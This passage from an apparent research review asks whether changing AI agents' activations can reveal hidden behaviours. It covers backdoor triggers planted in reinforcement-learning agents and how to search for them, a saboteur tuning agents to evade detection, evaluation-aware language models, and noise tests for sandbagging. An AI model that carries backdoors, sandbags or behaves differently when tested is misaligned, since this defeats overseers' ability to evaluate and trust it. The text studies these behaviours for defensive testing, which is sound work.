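where c measures how strongly a tiny step along v affects the action probabilities. This is sensible when the policy is undecided, as it is in the gridworld. It breaks down for the warehouse robot, whose action does not respond to a tiny step at all. Then c is zero, and the formula permits a change of any size. Poupart and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem with another method in their comparison, where c was nearly zero for one of the changes and the results became less stable.

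Their chess experiments show how much the choice of layer matters. They used a network that predicts human moves and fitted separate changes for three tactics: forks, pins and skewers. With the same limit on the effect, a change in the first of the network's six main blocks raised the typical probability of the correct move by about 52%. A change in the last block raised it by about 16%, and one in the output stage by about 10%. Combining the changes for all three tactics in the output stage made the correct moves less probable than before. This fits the advice to make changes before the policy selects an action, although a chess tactic is not a deployment cue.

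In simulated football, the same method raised the number of completed passes per match from 6.0 to 29.8 for a team that rarely passed. A random change with a similar effect on the action probabilities left the number at 5.6. The results varied widely across the five matches and depended on which matches the researchers had used to fit the change. For another team, a change meant to encourage passing coincided with a drop from 70.2 completed passes to 28.2. If a tester tries to bring out a forbidden behavior this way and it doesn't appear, the change may have pushed the policy in the wrong direction.

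### Robots that take written instructions

Several studies change the activations of robot policies that, unlike the warehouse robot, take a written instruction along with the camera images. Researchers can redirect such a robot by rewording its instruction, and can sometimes use the model's vocabulary to interpret its activations. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, picked out units associated with words such as "fast" and "slow" and held their activations at a fixed value. In simulation, the robot's hand moved about 28% farther on average with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, trained classifiers on the activations from up to ten successful and ten failed runs of each task, then used the classifiers' weights to change the activations. This raised the average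 success rate on 15 simulated tasks from 44.4% to 66.2%. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them into the same policy while it faced a different scene and instruction. A real robot arm switched to the recorded task in 44 of 52 trials, compared with 0 of 49 with no change and 1 of 48 with random changes of the same size. In simulation, the robot's movements followed the recorded task in 52.1% to 99.8% of clear cases across five policies. Grant and colleagues also tested a policy that takes no instructions, but the procedure left its actions unchanged in its ten runs, so the test provides no evidence on whether the results carry over to robots without language.

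### Whether any study found an unseen behavior

In these seven studies, changing the agents' internals switched their goals, plans, tactics or tasks. None used such a change to discover a harmful behavior that ordinary tests had missed. The researchers had already seen the behavior, had examples of both conditions, or had decided in advance what they wanted the agent to do.

Lei and colleagues show most clearly how much a method can depend on having failures to learn from. To get both successes and failures, they chose tasks on which the unmodified policy succeeded between about 10% and 85% of the time, and left out whole categories of tasks on which it almost always failed or almost always succeeded. An agent with a clean test record would be in the group that almost always succeeds, so their method would have no failed runs to train on. Remman and colleagues likewise selected policies with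 a high average reward but a low minimum, to have failures to study.

Häon and colleagues need no examples of this kind, because they choose units by the words associated with them. A tester could try this with words for harmful behavior, but would have to think of the right word. In a policy without a vocabulary, the units have no associated words.

Researchers could also adjust their changes until they worked, because they knew which behavior to look for. Mini and colleagues tuned the size of their edits to make the maze agent easier to redirect. Lei and colleagues tried five strengths on each task and reversed the direction if the success rate kept falling as the strength increased. If a tester is looking for an unknown failure and a change produces none, the tester cannot tell whether the change was badly tuned or the policy is safe.

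Grant and colleagues recorded a robot policy's activations for picking up an object, then moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters. When they wrote the recorded activations into the policy, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials. It picked up the wrong block if one was there, and otherwise closed its hand on empty air. They think this explains why such robots often fail when someone moves an object slightly.

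A simpler reading is that the recorded activations acted much like recorded motor commands. The policy had computed them from a scene with the object in its old place, so it is not surprising that they sent the arm there. The researchers also made the change in two layers near the end of the 18 that produce the arm's movements, which comes close to replaying motor commands. Without the change, the arm went to the object's new position. The trials with random changes rule out a general disturbance as the cause, but only a comparison with replayed motor commands could show that the activations contain anything more. The empty grasp is therefore not yet evidence of what the robot would do in use.

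Random changes are also too weak a control for a test that searches for the worst outcome. The comparisons in Sokoban, in football and on the robot arm show that a well-chosen change has an effect that a random one usually doesn't. But a search for the worst change can make even a harmless agent fail, so running the same search on a similar agent that lacks the behavior would be a more useful control.

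The maze agents would allow such a comparison. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, each with the cheese confined to a top-right region of a different size, from one square to 15 by 15. According to Mini and colleagues, the two networks with the smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares, while the others sometimes did. One team could give another all 15 networks and only mazes with the cheese in the corner, ask which networks would ignore cheese elsewhere, and then check the answers by moving the cheese. Planting a trigger in an agent has the same advantage, because the people who plant it can keep the answer from the testers.

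## Experiments with triggers planted in trained agents

Researchers can measure how well a test works by planting the hidden behavior themselves. They train an agent to act normally until its observations contain a chosen trigger, and to do something else afterwards. Because they know what they planted, they can count the test's misses and false alarms.

Most of this work comes from computer security, where researchers worry that a supplier might sell or share a sabotaged policy. They call the planted behavior a backdoor. They have mostly worked on recognizing a trigger when it appears during use and on finding one before release by testing situations in a simulator. A third task is to bring out the hidden behavior by changing the agent's activations, without showing it the trigger. Success would be the most direct evidence that changing activations can reveal behavior whose trigger nobody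 can build.

### How researchers plant a trigger

*Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment with an agent trained to cross a grid full of holes while seeing only the 3 by 3 squares around it. The agent's user wants it to reach the top right corner, but a saboteur wants it to go to the top left. In some training episodes, a colored patch appeared in the agent's view for a single step. The agent earned its reward at the top left in those episodes and at the top right in the others.

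The agent could learn this because its network included an LSTM, a common type of memory that uses learned gates to control what it stores, keeps and passes on. On a 19 by 19 grid with 19 holes, the sabotaged agent reached the top right in 96.2% of 1,000 runs without the patch, and the top left in 99.4% of runs with it. An agent trained without a trigger reached the top right in 99.5% of runs, so a user who ran only ordinary tests would have had little reason to suspect the sabotaged one.

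The colored patch never appears in a normal grid, so a filter for strange inputs might catch it. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) instead builds triggers from things the environment can already produce. In its LavaWorld, the agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. The lava forms a river with one gap and a separate line of three squares. When the line and the river form a cross or a T, training rewards the agent only for stepping into that shape. The trained agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger, and walked into the lava shape in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

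A trigger can also be another agent's behavior. *BACKDOORL* (2021) describes a method for two-player games that starts with a scripted player, which plays to win until its opponent makes certain movements and then loses as fast as it can. A single network then learns to imitate recordings of this player. The trigger is short, to escape notice, so the network has to remember having seen it.

### What planting leaves out

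An agent with a planted trigger has practiced its hidden behavior many times with the trigger in view. Planting therefore guarantees much of what we would have to assume about other agents to justify activation tests: that the policy represents the condition, acts on it, and has learned the skill the behavior requires. The warehouse robot, by contrast, never saw real camera noise in training, and its hidden unit h stayed at zero throughout. A test that works on planted agents could still fail on an agent that picked up its condition by accident.

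Planted triggers can also be harder to detect than flaws that arise by accident in training, because a saboteur can design a backdoor to defeat a particular test. Cryptographers have proved that some planted triggers are undetectable by any efficient test.

Yang and colleagues also found a trigger they had not planted. On a 23 by 23 grid without holes, a layout it had not trained on, their sabotaged agent went to the top left in all 1,000 runs, although no patch ever appeared. With no holes to place at random, the runs were identical, so they count as a single case. Somewhere between steps 23 and 30, an ordinary sequence of observations and moves changed the same memory values that the patch would have changed. Yang and colleagues found other such sequences, mostly in environments quite unlike those used in training, and some switched the hidden behavior off instead of on.

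Nobody chose these conditions, so they are more like a deployment cue than the colored patch is. But the behavior they triggered was still planted, and the experiment doesn't show how often training produces such behavior on its own. It does show that a backdoor may have more triggers than its maker knows about. Extra triggers give a tester more ways to set off the backdoor, but they also mean that avoiding the known trigger isn't enough to keep the agent safe.

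### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

Some defenses try to remove a trigger from the observation before the agent receives it. Bharti and colleagues published one in 2022 that collects clean observations, calculates the directions in which they vary, and deletes any part of a new observation that lies outside those directions. In their test on the Atari game Breakout, the defense removed the trigger, a white square three pixels wide in a corner of the screen.

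Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, planted a different trigger, a single missing tile, in the same game. The filter did not remove the trigger or restore the agent's score, even when it was trained on 32,768 clean samples. Keeping more or fewer directions made little difference. The filter probably failed because tiles often disappear in normal play, so a missing tile lies in a direction it has learned to keep. It also took several days to run, longer than it took to train the agent.

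Vyas and colleagues call the missing tile an in-distribution trigger but also say that the game's mechanics make it practically impossible. It would not qualify under Ashcraft and Karra's definition, which requires that the environment can produce the observation. A filter of this kind accepts familiar elements even when their combination is impossible.

Vyas and colleagues then asked whether a trigger that is hard to spot in the image is easier to spot in the policy's activations. They used LavaWorld, again with a cross of lava as the trigger, and trained one normal agent and one with a backdoor. Both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes without the trigger. They recorded the activations of 256 units in the policy network at 3,682 moments when the goal was in view and at 3,219 moments in episodes with the trigger. Many units had clearly different activations in the two cases, and some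 responded much more strongly to the trigger.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a green square and a cross of lava look different, and a network without a backdoor would also respond differently to them. A better comparison would use the same lava squares with the line moved slightly away from the river, and repeat the measurement on the normal agent. Any difference that appeared only in the sabotaged agent would then be more likely to come from the backdoor.

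The detector itself is simple, and it learns only from clean episodes:

1. Record the activations of 64 units over 10,000 episodes without a trigger.
2. For each unit, find a low and a high limit that it rarely crosses, such as its 2nd and 98th percentiles.
3. During use, count the units whose activations lie outside their limits.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold.

The threshold is necessary because some units will be outside their limits even on clean data. With limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, each unit is outside 4% of the time, so on average about 2.6 of the 64 units are outside at once.

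Vyas and colleagues tried nine pairs of limits with 80 thresholds each. The best setting flagged 92% of the episodes with a trigger and 3% of those without. Finding the best of these 720 settings required episodes with the trigger, which someone defending against an unknown backdoor would not have. The choice may not matter much, though, because for most of the nine pairs, the detector had a more than 95% chance of ranking a random triggered episode as more suspicious than a random clean one.

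A false alarm rate of 3% is high if triggers are rare. Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger. In 100,000 episodes, the detector would catch 92 of the 100 triggers and raise about 3,000 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. So many false alarms could still be acceptable if an alarm just makes a car slow down and hand over control to a person, which is the kind of response Vyas and colleagues have in mind.

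A detector like this would detect the warehouse robot's threshold. The unit h is 0 on every simulated image, so both of its limits are 0, and its value of 0.15 on the real floor lies outside them. But the lamps, people and goods on the real floor are also new and would push many other units past their limits, so the detector would also raise an alarm for a harmless robot.

The same problem arises in recent work on robots that take written instructions. *TMT* (2026) notes that an unfamiliar task can harmlessly shift a robot's observations and activations, so a detector must distinguish this shift from a trigger's effect. It also describes the opposite difficulty, in which a sabotaged robot reaches for the wrong object through movements that each look normal. A detector that has learned what normal movements look like may miss this. This second case resembles a malign failure in Christiano's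 sense.

A defense can also monitor the agent's behavior for drift instead of its activations. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) presents one that needs no knowledge of the trigger, no reward signal and no retraining. Such a defense can react only after the behavior has begun to change, which may be early enough in a game but not for a robot whose first wrong movement causes damage.

All these methods work only once the trigger appears. They may limit the harm a deployed agent does, but they give no information about an agent whose trigger has not yet appeared, so they cannot replace a test before release.

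### Searching for a trigger before release

To find a trigger in advance, a tester can have a program try out situations and reward it when the agent fails. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this for two-player games in which simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants" race past each other, block each other's way or wrestle. The triggers, planted with *BackdooRL*, were movements by the opponent.

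Their method trains an opponent for the agent under test, whose own policy stays fixed. The opponent moves for N steps, 10 in the humanoid games and 40 in the ant game. It then stands still for 50 steps while the program watches how the agent gets on. The trained opponent tries to maximize

Σ −γᵗ R(t) + γᴺ B,

where the sum runs over the first N steps, R(t) is the agent's reward at step t, and γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count a little less. B is a bonus of 1,000 if the agent fails badly in the 50 steps that follow, and a penalty of 1,000 if it does not.

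The waiting period is there because a sabotaged agent does not collapse at once. The opponent stands still during those steps and can't push the humanoid over, so a fall is more likely to be caused by something in the humanoid's own policy.

For humanoids, "fails badly" means falling over. Ants are too stable for that, so Guo and colleagues set a limit based on the agent's reward. They let the agent play 500 times against a motionless opponent and measured how much its losses varied. A sequence of movements counts as a trigger if it causes a loss above

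median + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where MAD is the median distance of the losses from their own median. If the losses followed a bell curve, this limit would lie four standard deviations above the middle, and chance alone would exceed it about once in 30,000 runs.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 sabotaged and 50 normal agents for each kind of body and game. They repeated the search under 500 different random starting conditions, since an agent may respond to a trigger from one starting position but not another. Within 2,000 rounds of training, the share of starting conditions that led to a trigger was at least 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. They classified an agent as sabotaged if any search succeeded, and within 2,500 rounds they had classified every agent correctly.

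A search that usually fails can still produce a perfect score if it is repeated enough times. If each search had an independent 11.6% chance of success, all 60 would fail only about once in 1,600 cases. Repetition also gives a normal agent more chances to fail the test by accident, which makes the absence of false alarms more impressive. Still, zero false alarms among 50 agents is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6% for that game.

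The normal agents also differed from the sabotaged ones in ways other than the backdoor. Every sabotaged agent had an LSTM, which gave it a memory, but the normal agents had no memory in three of the four games. The sabotaged agents had also learned by imitation, which might make them more fragile even without a backdoor. In the wrestling game, Guo and colleagues found that nearly any unfamiliar movement could make a sabotaged agent fail, and even an untrained opponent might cause this. They suspect that these agents had adapted too closely to normal opponents. A better control would be an agent that had a memory and learned by imitation but had no trigger.

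In several games, the movements the search found looked close to the planted ones, and in every game they looked quite different from normal movements. They were not necessarily exact copies, but they had a similar effect on the agent's reward. An inexact match doesn't matter when testing whether an agent is safe, but it leaves some doubt about whether the search found the planted condition, because the agent may have a second weakness that nobody planted.

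Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, search for the same kind of trigger without training an opponent. Their program builds a tree of possible movements, as a chess program does. It looks for the sequence a₁, …, a_T of opponent actions that maximizes

the expected value of Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × (−R(t)),

which is the agent's total loss over T steps. Each round of the search follows a promising branch, adds a new action at its end, simulates what happens, and passes the worst outcome for the agent back up the branch. The program sometimes picks the new action at random. Otherwise it picks one from the region around the best action so far, meaning all the actions that lie closer to that one than to any other it has tried.

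The researchers planted triggers in ten policies for each environment. Besides ants and humanoids, they used a controller for a simulated mobile phone network, in which the trigger was a pattern of signals from one phone. They sorted the network controllers by how often the trigger set off the hidden behavior. For each method, they ran searches from 500 random starting conditions, with up to 1,000 episodes each, and counted how many searches found a trigger.

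| Method | Ants | Humanoids | Network, trigger nearly always works | Network, trigger sometimes works | Network, trigger rarely works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 58.6% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | 59.5% | 60.9% | 94.9% | 48.4% | 12.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 94.6% | 99.7% | 93.6% | 90.6% | 73.5% |

Tree search also needed fewer simulated steps per trigger, averaging 46 for humanoids and 384 for ants, compared with 765 and 1,296 for the trained opponent. Part of tree search's lead in the table comes from the limit of 1,000 episodes. The trained opponent reached about 80% on humanoids in its original experiments, which allowed 3,000 episodes.

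Random actions did almost as well as the trained opponent against ants. With 1,000 tries per search, a random sequence would have to succeed only about once in 1,100 tries for 58.6% of searches to find a trigger. Chen and colleagues suggest that an ant's limited range of movement makes it easy to stumble on a trigger. The tree search found no triggers in agents without a backdoor, although it is much better than random actions at driving the reward down. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the reward limit for ants is too easy to exceed. The ant results are still a poor measure of how well a search would do against a rare trigger. The network controllers in the last column are a better measure, and even the best method failed in about a quarter of its searches on them.

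Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search cannot cover every sequence and may miss rare triggers. They recommend repeating it with different random starts. This helps if the trigger is among the actions the program can try, but repetition will not produce real camera noise or the factors of RSA-2048.

Their Atari experiments show how easily the first two tasks can be confused. The trigger is a small patch of pixels. The program divides the screen into 49 cells, covers each in turn and checks whether the agent's action changes. When covering exactly one cell changed the action, that cell contained the trigger in 70% to 94% of cases, depending on the shape of the patch. But the patch was already present in roughly one in ten of the frames the program examined, so the program could locate a trigger without having to invent one.

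Both methods also depend on what the program counts as failure. Guo and colleagues tested this by acting as a saboteur who knows their method. They trained agents to lose more slowly after the trigger, until the search no longer found anything. This worked in all four games, after 10 to 13 attempts in each. The new agents took 14% to 59% more steps to fail, and the backdoor lost at least 19.6% of its effectiveness. Guo and colleagues conclude that a saboteur would have little reason to evade the search this way.

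That reply is less reassuring for behavior that nobody planted. A saboteur in a race wants the agent to lose before the race ends, but an agent with its own goal may have months to pursue it and might keep earning nearly full reward meanwhile. A search that waits 50 steps for the reward to collapse would miss this behavior. Chen and colleagues allow testers to replace the reward with a rule for the outcome they fear, such as a fall. For the warehouse robot, the rule could be the one-meter limit on leaving its route. The testers would have to think of the right rule in advance, as with any judge.

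### Producing the hidden behavior without the trigger

Yang and colleagues did an informal version of the third task. They ran a normal and a sabotaged agent 350 times each on 27 by 27 grids with 90 to 100 holes, with and without the colored patch, which always appeared at step 12, and compared the values in the agents' memories. Some values did not react to the patch, and others jumped but soon returned to normal. A few changed at step 12 and stayed changed for a long time, but only in the sabotaged agent, as one would expect if they stored which corner the agent should head for.

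The researchers then overwrote some of these lasting values while the agent was walking. The agent still avoided the holes, but it changed its destination from the user's corner to the saboteur's, or the reverse. The researchers saw something similar in other sabotaged agents.

This is the kind of result testers want from an activation test, because the change brought out a hidden behavior in full without the trigger, and the agent carried it out competently. It also supports the idea that changing a memory can stand in for a past event, since the agent acted as if it had seen a patch that never appeared. The result goes further than the edits to the maze and Sokoban agents because ordinary tests would rarely have revealed the behavior.

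Yang and colleagues found which memory values to edit by showing the agent the trigger and watching which parts of its memory reacted, so the test was not blind. A tester without the trigger would see these values stay within their normal range in almost every run and would have no reason to single them out. Yang and colleagues also give no success rate for their edits and no comparison with edits to other memory values or to the normal agent. The later studies by Ashcraft and Karra, Vyas, Guo and Chen did not attempt a blind test. So none of these experiments on agents that do not work in language shows that a search through activations can discover a planted behavior when the searcher does not know the trigger.

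The blind version looks feasible for an agent this small. Yang's main example had 96 LSTM units, each with a stored value and an output, for 192 numbers in total. Setting each number in turn to ten different values, with 100 runs per setting, would take 192,000 runs of a simple grid game. If the destination depended on two numbers at once, testing every pair the same way would take over 180 million runs, and a tester would probably need a gradient to guide the search.

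The result would be hard to interpret without a normal agent for comparison. Yang and colleagues expect that a normal agent would also need lasting memory values in some layouts, for instance to complete a long U-turn out of a dead end. Overwriting such a value could send a harmless agent to the wrong side of the grid, and a judge who saw only where it ended up might mistake this for a hidden goal.

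## What comparable tests on language models found

Researchers have tried to change what language models seem to assume about whether they are in a test. None of the studies of game players, vehicles and robots tried this with their agents, so the language model experiments are the most direct evidence on the idea.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most current models are transformers, networks that compute a separate set of activations for each token at every layer, using information from earlier tokens.

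### Steering a model away from the idea of a test

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, first trained a model to behave differently in tests. They gave it documents that described it as using type hints in Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. (Type hints are optional notes on what kind of value a variable holds.) The documents also stated that a particular cue always means a test. The researchers then rewarded the model in further training for writing type hints in test settings, and the finished model wrote them more often in tests than in deployment.

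The researchers then added a steering vector, a fixed change to the activations, built from the contrast between texts about evaluation and texts about deployment. With the vector added, the model wrote code as it would in deployment, even when the cue was present. They had computed the vector from the original model, before the special training, so it contained no information about type hints or the cue.

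This comes closer to a blind test than any of the work on planted triggers. Yang and colleagues found which memory values to overwrite by showing their grid agent the trigger, whereas Hua and colleagues needed only the general idea of an evaluation. But Hua and colleagues still knew which behavior to look for and could tell when the vector was working. The training documents had also explicitly linked the behavior to the concept of evaluation, so the model probably represented the condition for the behavior in much the same terms as the vector changes. A policy that accidentally learned to depend on camera noise has no such concept for a vector to act on.

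The AI company Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model that nobody had deliberately trained to recognize tests. According to the model's system card (2025), suppressing internal representations related to evaluation made it misbehave more often in some tests. The model may have behaved better without the suppression because it suspected a test. But changing the activations can also damage good behavior directly, so such a result needs a comparison with random changes of the same size, and preferably with changes along other meaningful directions.

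### Interventions that changed nothing

A grid-world experiment shows that changing a language model's activations can easily have no effect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a maze written as text and had it choose one move at a time. A small trained network could read a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, with about 70% of the squares correct. A linear probe did much worse, at 39.1% on 11-by-11 grids.

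The researchers then tried to change the agent's moves by patching, or recording activations on one input and writing them into a run on another. They used pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common. The agent chose a best move on both grids before patching, so changing the grid should have changed the move.

They patched layers 7, 15 and 23 one at a time, at four places in the text, including all the grid tokens. The agent's move did not change in any of 456 runs. Patching all the layers at once changed it, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs, so the patching had not broken the model.

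This result suggests that changing only some of the activations can mislead a tester. If the researchers had replaced the activations of every token at one layer, the rest of the network would have computed exactly what it computes for the other grid, and the move would have had to change. They replaced only some tokens, so later layers could still use information about the original grid from the others. The model's written reasoning may have been one source of that information, since it usually settles the move before the answer begins. A partial change could fail for the same reason on a policy with a memory.

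The successful version is of little help to a tester. Replacing the grid tokens' activations in every layer is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and it requires activations recorded while the model reads that grid. In the warehouse case, a tester would therefore need the missing image to make the recording.

A model can also represent a difference clearly without changing its behavior in response. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, trained three small language models to play tic-tac-toe and then gave them boards that no legal game can reach. Probes on the activations at every layer separated these boards perfectly from legal ones, but the models still chose ordinary moves. Some of the impossible boards have too many of one symbol, so the probes may have relied only on symbol counts.

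### Random noise and deliberate underperformance

Testers can add noise to a model without knowing what its activations represent. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice and colleagues (2024) used noise to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test. They added random numbers to a model's weights, which disturbs its activations indirectly, and measured how its score changed. Noise normally lowers the score. But if a model is holding back, a little noise may disrupt whatever suppresses the right answers before it destroys the ability to produce them, and the score rises.

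The researchers told some models in the prompt to underperform. Others were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. For the prompted models, the researchers raised the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five random draws, and performance consistently improved. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of single trials showed a larger improvement than noise ever gave the same model on the same benchmark when it was not underperforming.

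Noise also raised the scores of the password-locked models, but never when the prompt contained the password. This is a good control because the model's weights are the same with and without the password, and only the underperformance differs. The researchers found no consistent relation between the amount of noise and the improvement across models and benchmarks, so a tester has to try many noise levels.

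A later blind exercise was less encouraging about detecting sandbagging in general. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could examine the models' internals as well as their answers, but could not reliably identify the underperforming models. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out those models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved the honest models.

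The noise test is persuasive largely because random damage rarely makes a model better at mathematics, so an improvement is hard to explain as breakage. For most hidden behaviors in robots, there is no comparable improvement to look for. If noise makes the warehouse robot leave its route, the noise may have exposed a hidden condition or merely damaged its steering. The test would suit a robot suspected of working slowly on purpose, because if noise made it faster without more collisions, the result would be hard to explain any other way.

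### Estimating a probability without a failing input

Steering and noise are both meant to make the bad behavior happen. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead wants to estimate the probability of that behavior, which Hubinger's formula leaves unspecified, without producing it. ARC assumes it has a catastrophe detector, a network that reads the model's action and outputs 1 if the action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The model and detector together form one longer network, and the task is to find how often that network outputs 1 over a given distribution of inputs.

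In ARC's layer-by-layer modeling, the estimator never runs a particular input through the network:

1. Describe the inputs by a simple distribution, such as a bell curve with a given average for each value and a given tendency for each pair to vary together.
2. Calculate the averages and joint variation of the activations that the next layer would produce.
3. Replace the true distribution of those activations, which may have a complicated shape, with a bell curve that has the same averages and joint variation.
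4. Repeat up to the last layer and read off the probability of a 1.

In the warehouse robot example, this could reveal a failure that sampling misses. Suppose the robot's noise measure d is spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 on simulated images, with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.115. The robot leaves its route when d exceeds 0.9, which is 4.3 standard deviations above the average. A bell curve has about 7 in a million cases beyond that point, so the estimate is above zero even though no simulated image causes the failure.

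That number depends on the shape of the curve and contains no information about the warehouse. A harmless robot whose d could never reach 0.9 would get the same estimate.

ARC also hopes to break a rare event into more common parts. Suppose the detector flags a catastrophe only if an action is extreme in 20 specific ways at once, and each way corresponds to a feature in the model that is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active at once is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

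Multiplying the probabilities of several properties assumes that they are independent, which is a strong assumption. The essay *Low Probability Estimation*, by a former ARC researcher, considers a model that misbehaves when a prompt has three rare properties, each found in 2 of 10,000 samples. Multiplying gives a probability of 8 in a trillion, but the properties may be correlated. For example, rude prompts may also tend to be untrue. That correlation is a fact about the world, so even a perfect understanding of the network might not reveal it. ARC replies that the estimator needs only as much information about such correlations as the model has. The researcher spent a year at ARC and still could not explain what this standard means, except when a model explicitly estimates its own chances. In that case, the problem is to extract the estimate.

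### Recombining activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested a simpler method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which uses only the activations just before the output. It splits each recorded set of activations into a part a, which lies along a direction that favors the rare output, and a remainder b. They choose the split so that a and b are uncorrelated in the samples. They then treat them as fully independent and combine every a with every b, which turns n real samples into n² artificial ones.

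An invented example needs only four samples, with each part reduced to one number:

| Sample | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose the rare output appears when a + b exceeds 3. No sample has a sum that high, but if the a from sample 1 can occur with the b from sample 2, the sum is 4. This is one of 16 possible combinations, so the estimate is 1/16.

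If a and b are independent, that estimate is right, and the tester has learned from four samples about an event that none of them contained. If the four samples are the only possibilities, the event's true probability is zero. The correlation between a and b is zero in both cases, so the tester cannot use it to tell which case applies.

### The comparison with importance sampling

Wu and Hilton compared this method with importance sampling, which searches for failing inputs and then corrects for the search. In the earlier warehouse robot example, suppose the lamp flickers in 1% of images, and the robot leaves its route in 30% of those and in no others. A tester makes the lamp flicker in half of 1,000 test images and sees 150 failures. Flickering is 50 times as common in the test as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/50. The estimated failure rate is (150 × 1/50)/1,000 = 0.003, which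 is correct. It uses 150 failures, whereas 1,000 ordinary images would have produced about three.

The comparison used small language models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton defined eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of Python code, in which every token was independent of the others. For each kind of text and each model, they picked 256 tokens that the model would produce next with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They had measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

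Both versions of importance sampling beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat a method that fits a single bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The bell-curve method did barely better than guessing the same value for every token. *Low Probability Estimation* calls this a negative result for ARC's approach, which is accurate as a comparison of the methods.

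The contest favored methods that search, however. The researchers had to choose events that brute-force sampling could find, so that they would know the right answers, and a search might find inputs for those events too. ARC cares most about cases where no search succeeds. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives a sensible probability estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The example shows that an estimate can be possible where a search is not, but it doesn't establish that the method they tested would find the right estimate in a trained network.

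### The 2026 follow-up

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* tested the same models and kinds of text but ranked the methods differently. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided these zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest events. They attribute the overestimates to the method's independence step.

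Their own method works toward the rare output in stages. It draws many sets of activations from a distribution fitted to recorded ones, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, copies them, and varies the copies at random without letting them fall below that stage's cutoff. If each stage kept one set in ten and the target took six stages to reach, the estimate would be one in a million. In tuning, fitting bell curves typically gave about five times the error of fitting a distribution with heavier tails, which makes extreme values more likely.

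Which method wins depends on how the researchers score errors. Wu and Hilton's score is

r − ln r − 1,

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. With this score, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beats the new method, because erring on the high side is cheap. With a score that treats both errors about equally, the new method was the best of all on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model.

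Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, because an estimate of zero would make the score infinite. Parulekar and Liu correctly object that a tester would not have those probabilities. Removing the adjustment probably explains part of importance sampling's decline.

The new method's estimates vary more from token to token, and the extreme activations it finds may not correspond to any text. The reference values are also uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a typical error of 48%. Nobody has shown that the results hold for networks with more than four layers or for behavior that takes more than one token.

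### Two flaws that ARC found

ARC considers layer-by-layer modeling fundamentally flawed, in two ways that also bear on activation tests.

The method doesn't keep track of how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and checks whether the answers match. The answers always match, but an estimator that treats them as separate coin flips will put the chance of a match at 50%. ARC hopes to fix this by modeling all the layers together, so that the estimator can detect the repeated calculation.

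Even then, an estimator may still have the other flaw of allowing combinations of activations that no input could produce. If the network checks whether its activations are consistent, such an estimator will predict that the check sometimes fails, though it never does, and the estimate can be wrong by any amount.

If the estimator instead allows only combinations that some input produces, it can report a risk above zero only if a failing input exists. In some networks, deciding whether one exists is as hard as finding it. ARC imagines a function that is equally likely to output 0 on all N possible inputs or to output 1 on exactly one of them, with no feasible way to tell which. A sensible estimate of the chance of a 1 is 1/(2N), but this estimator can't give that answer and usually has to report zero.

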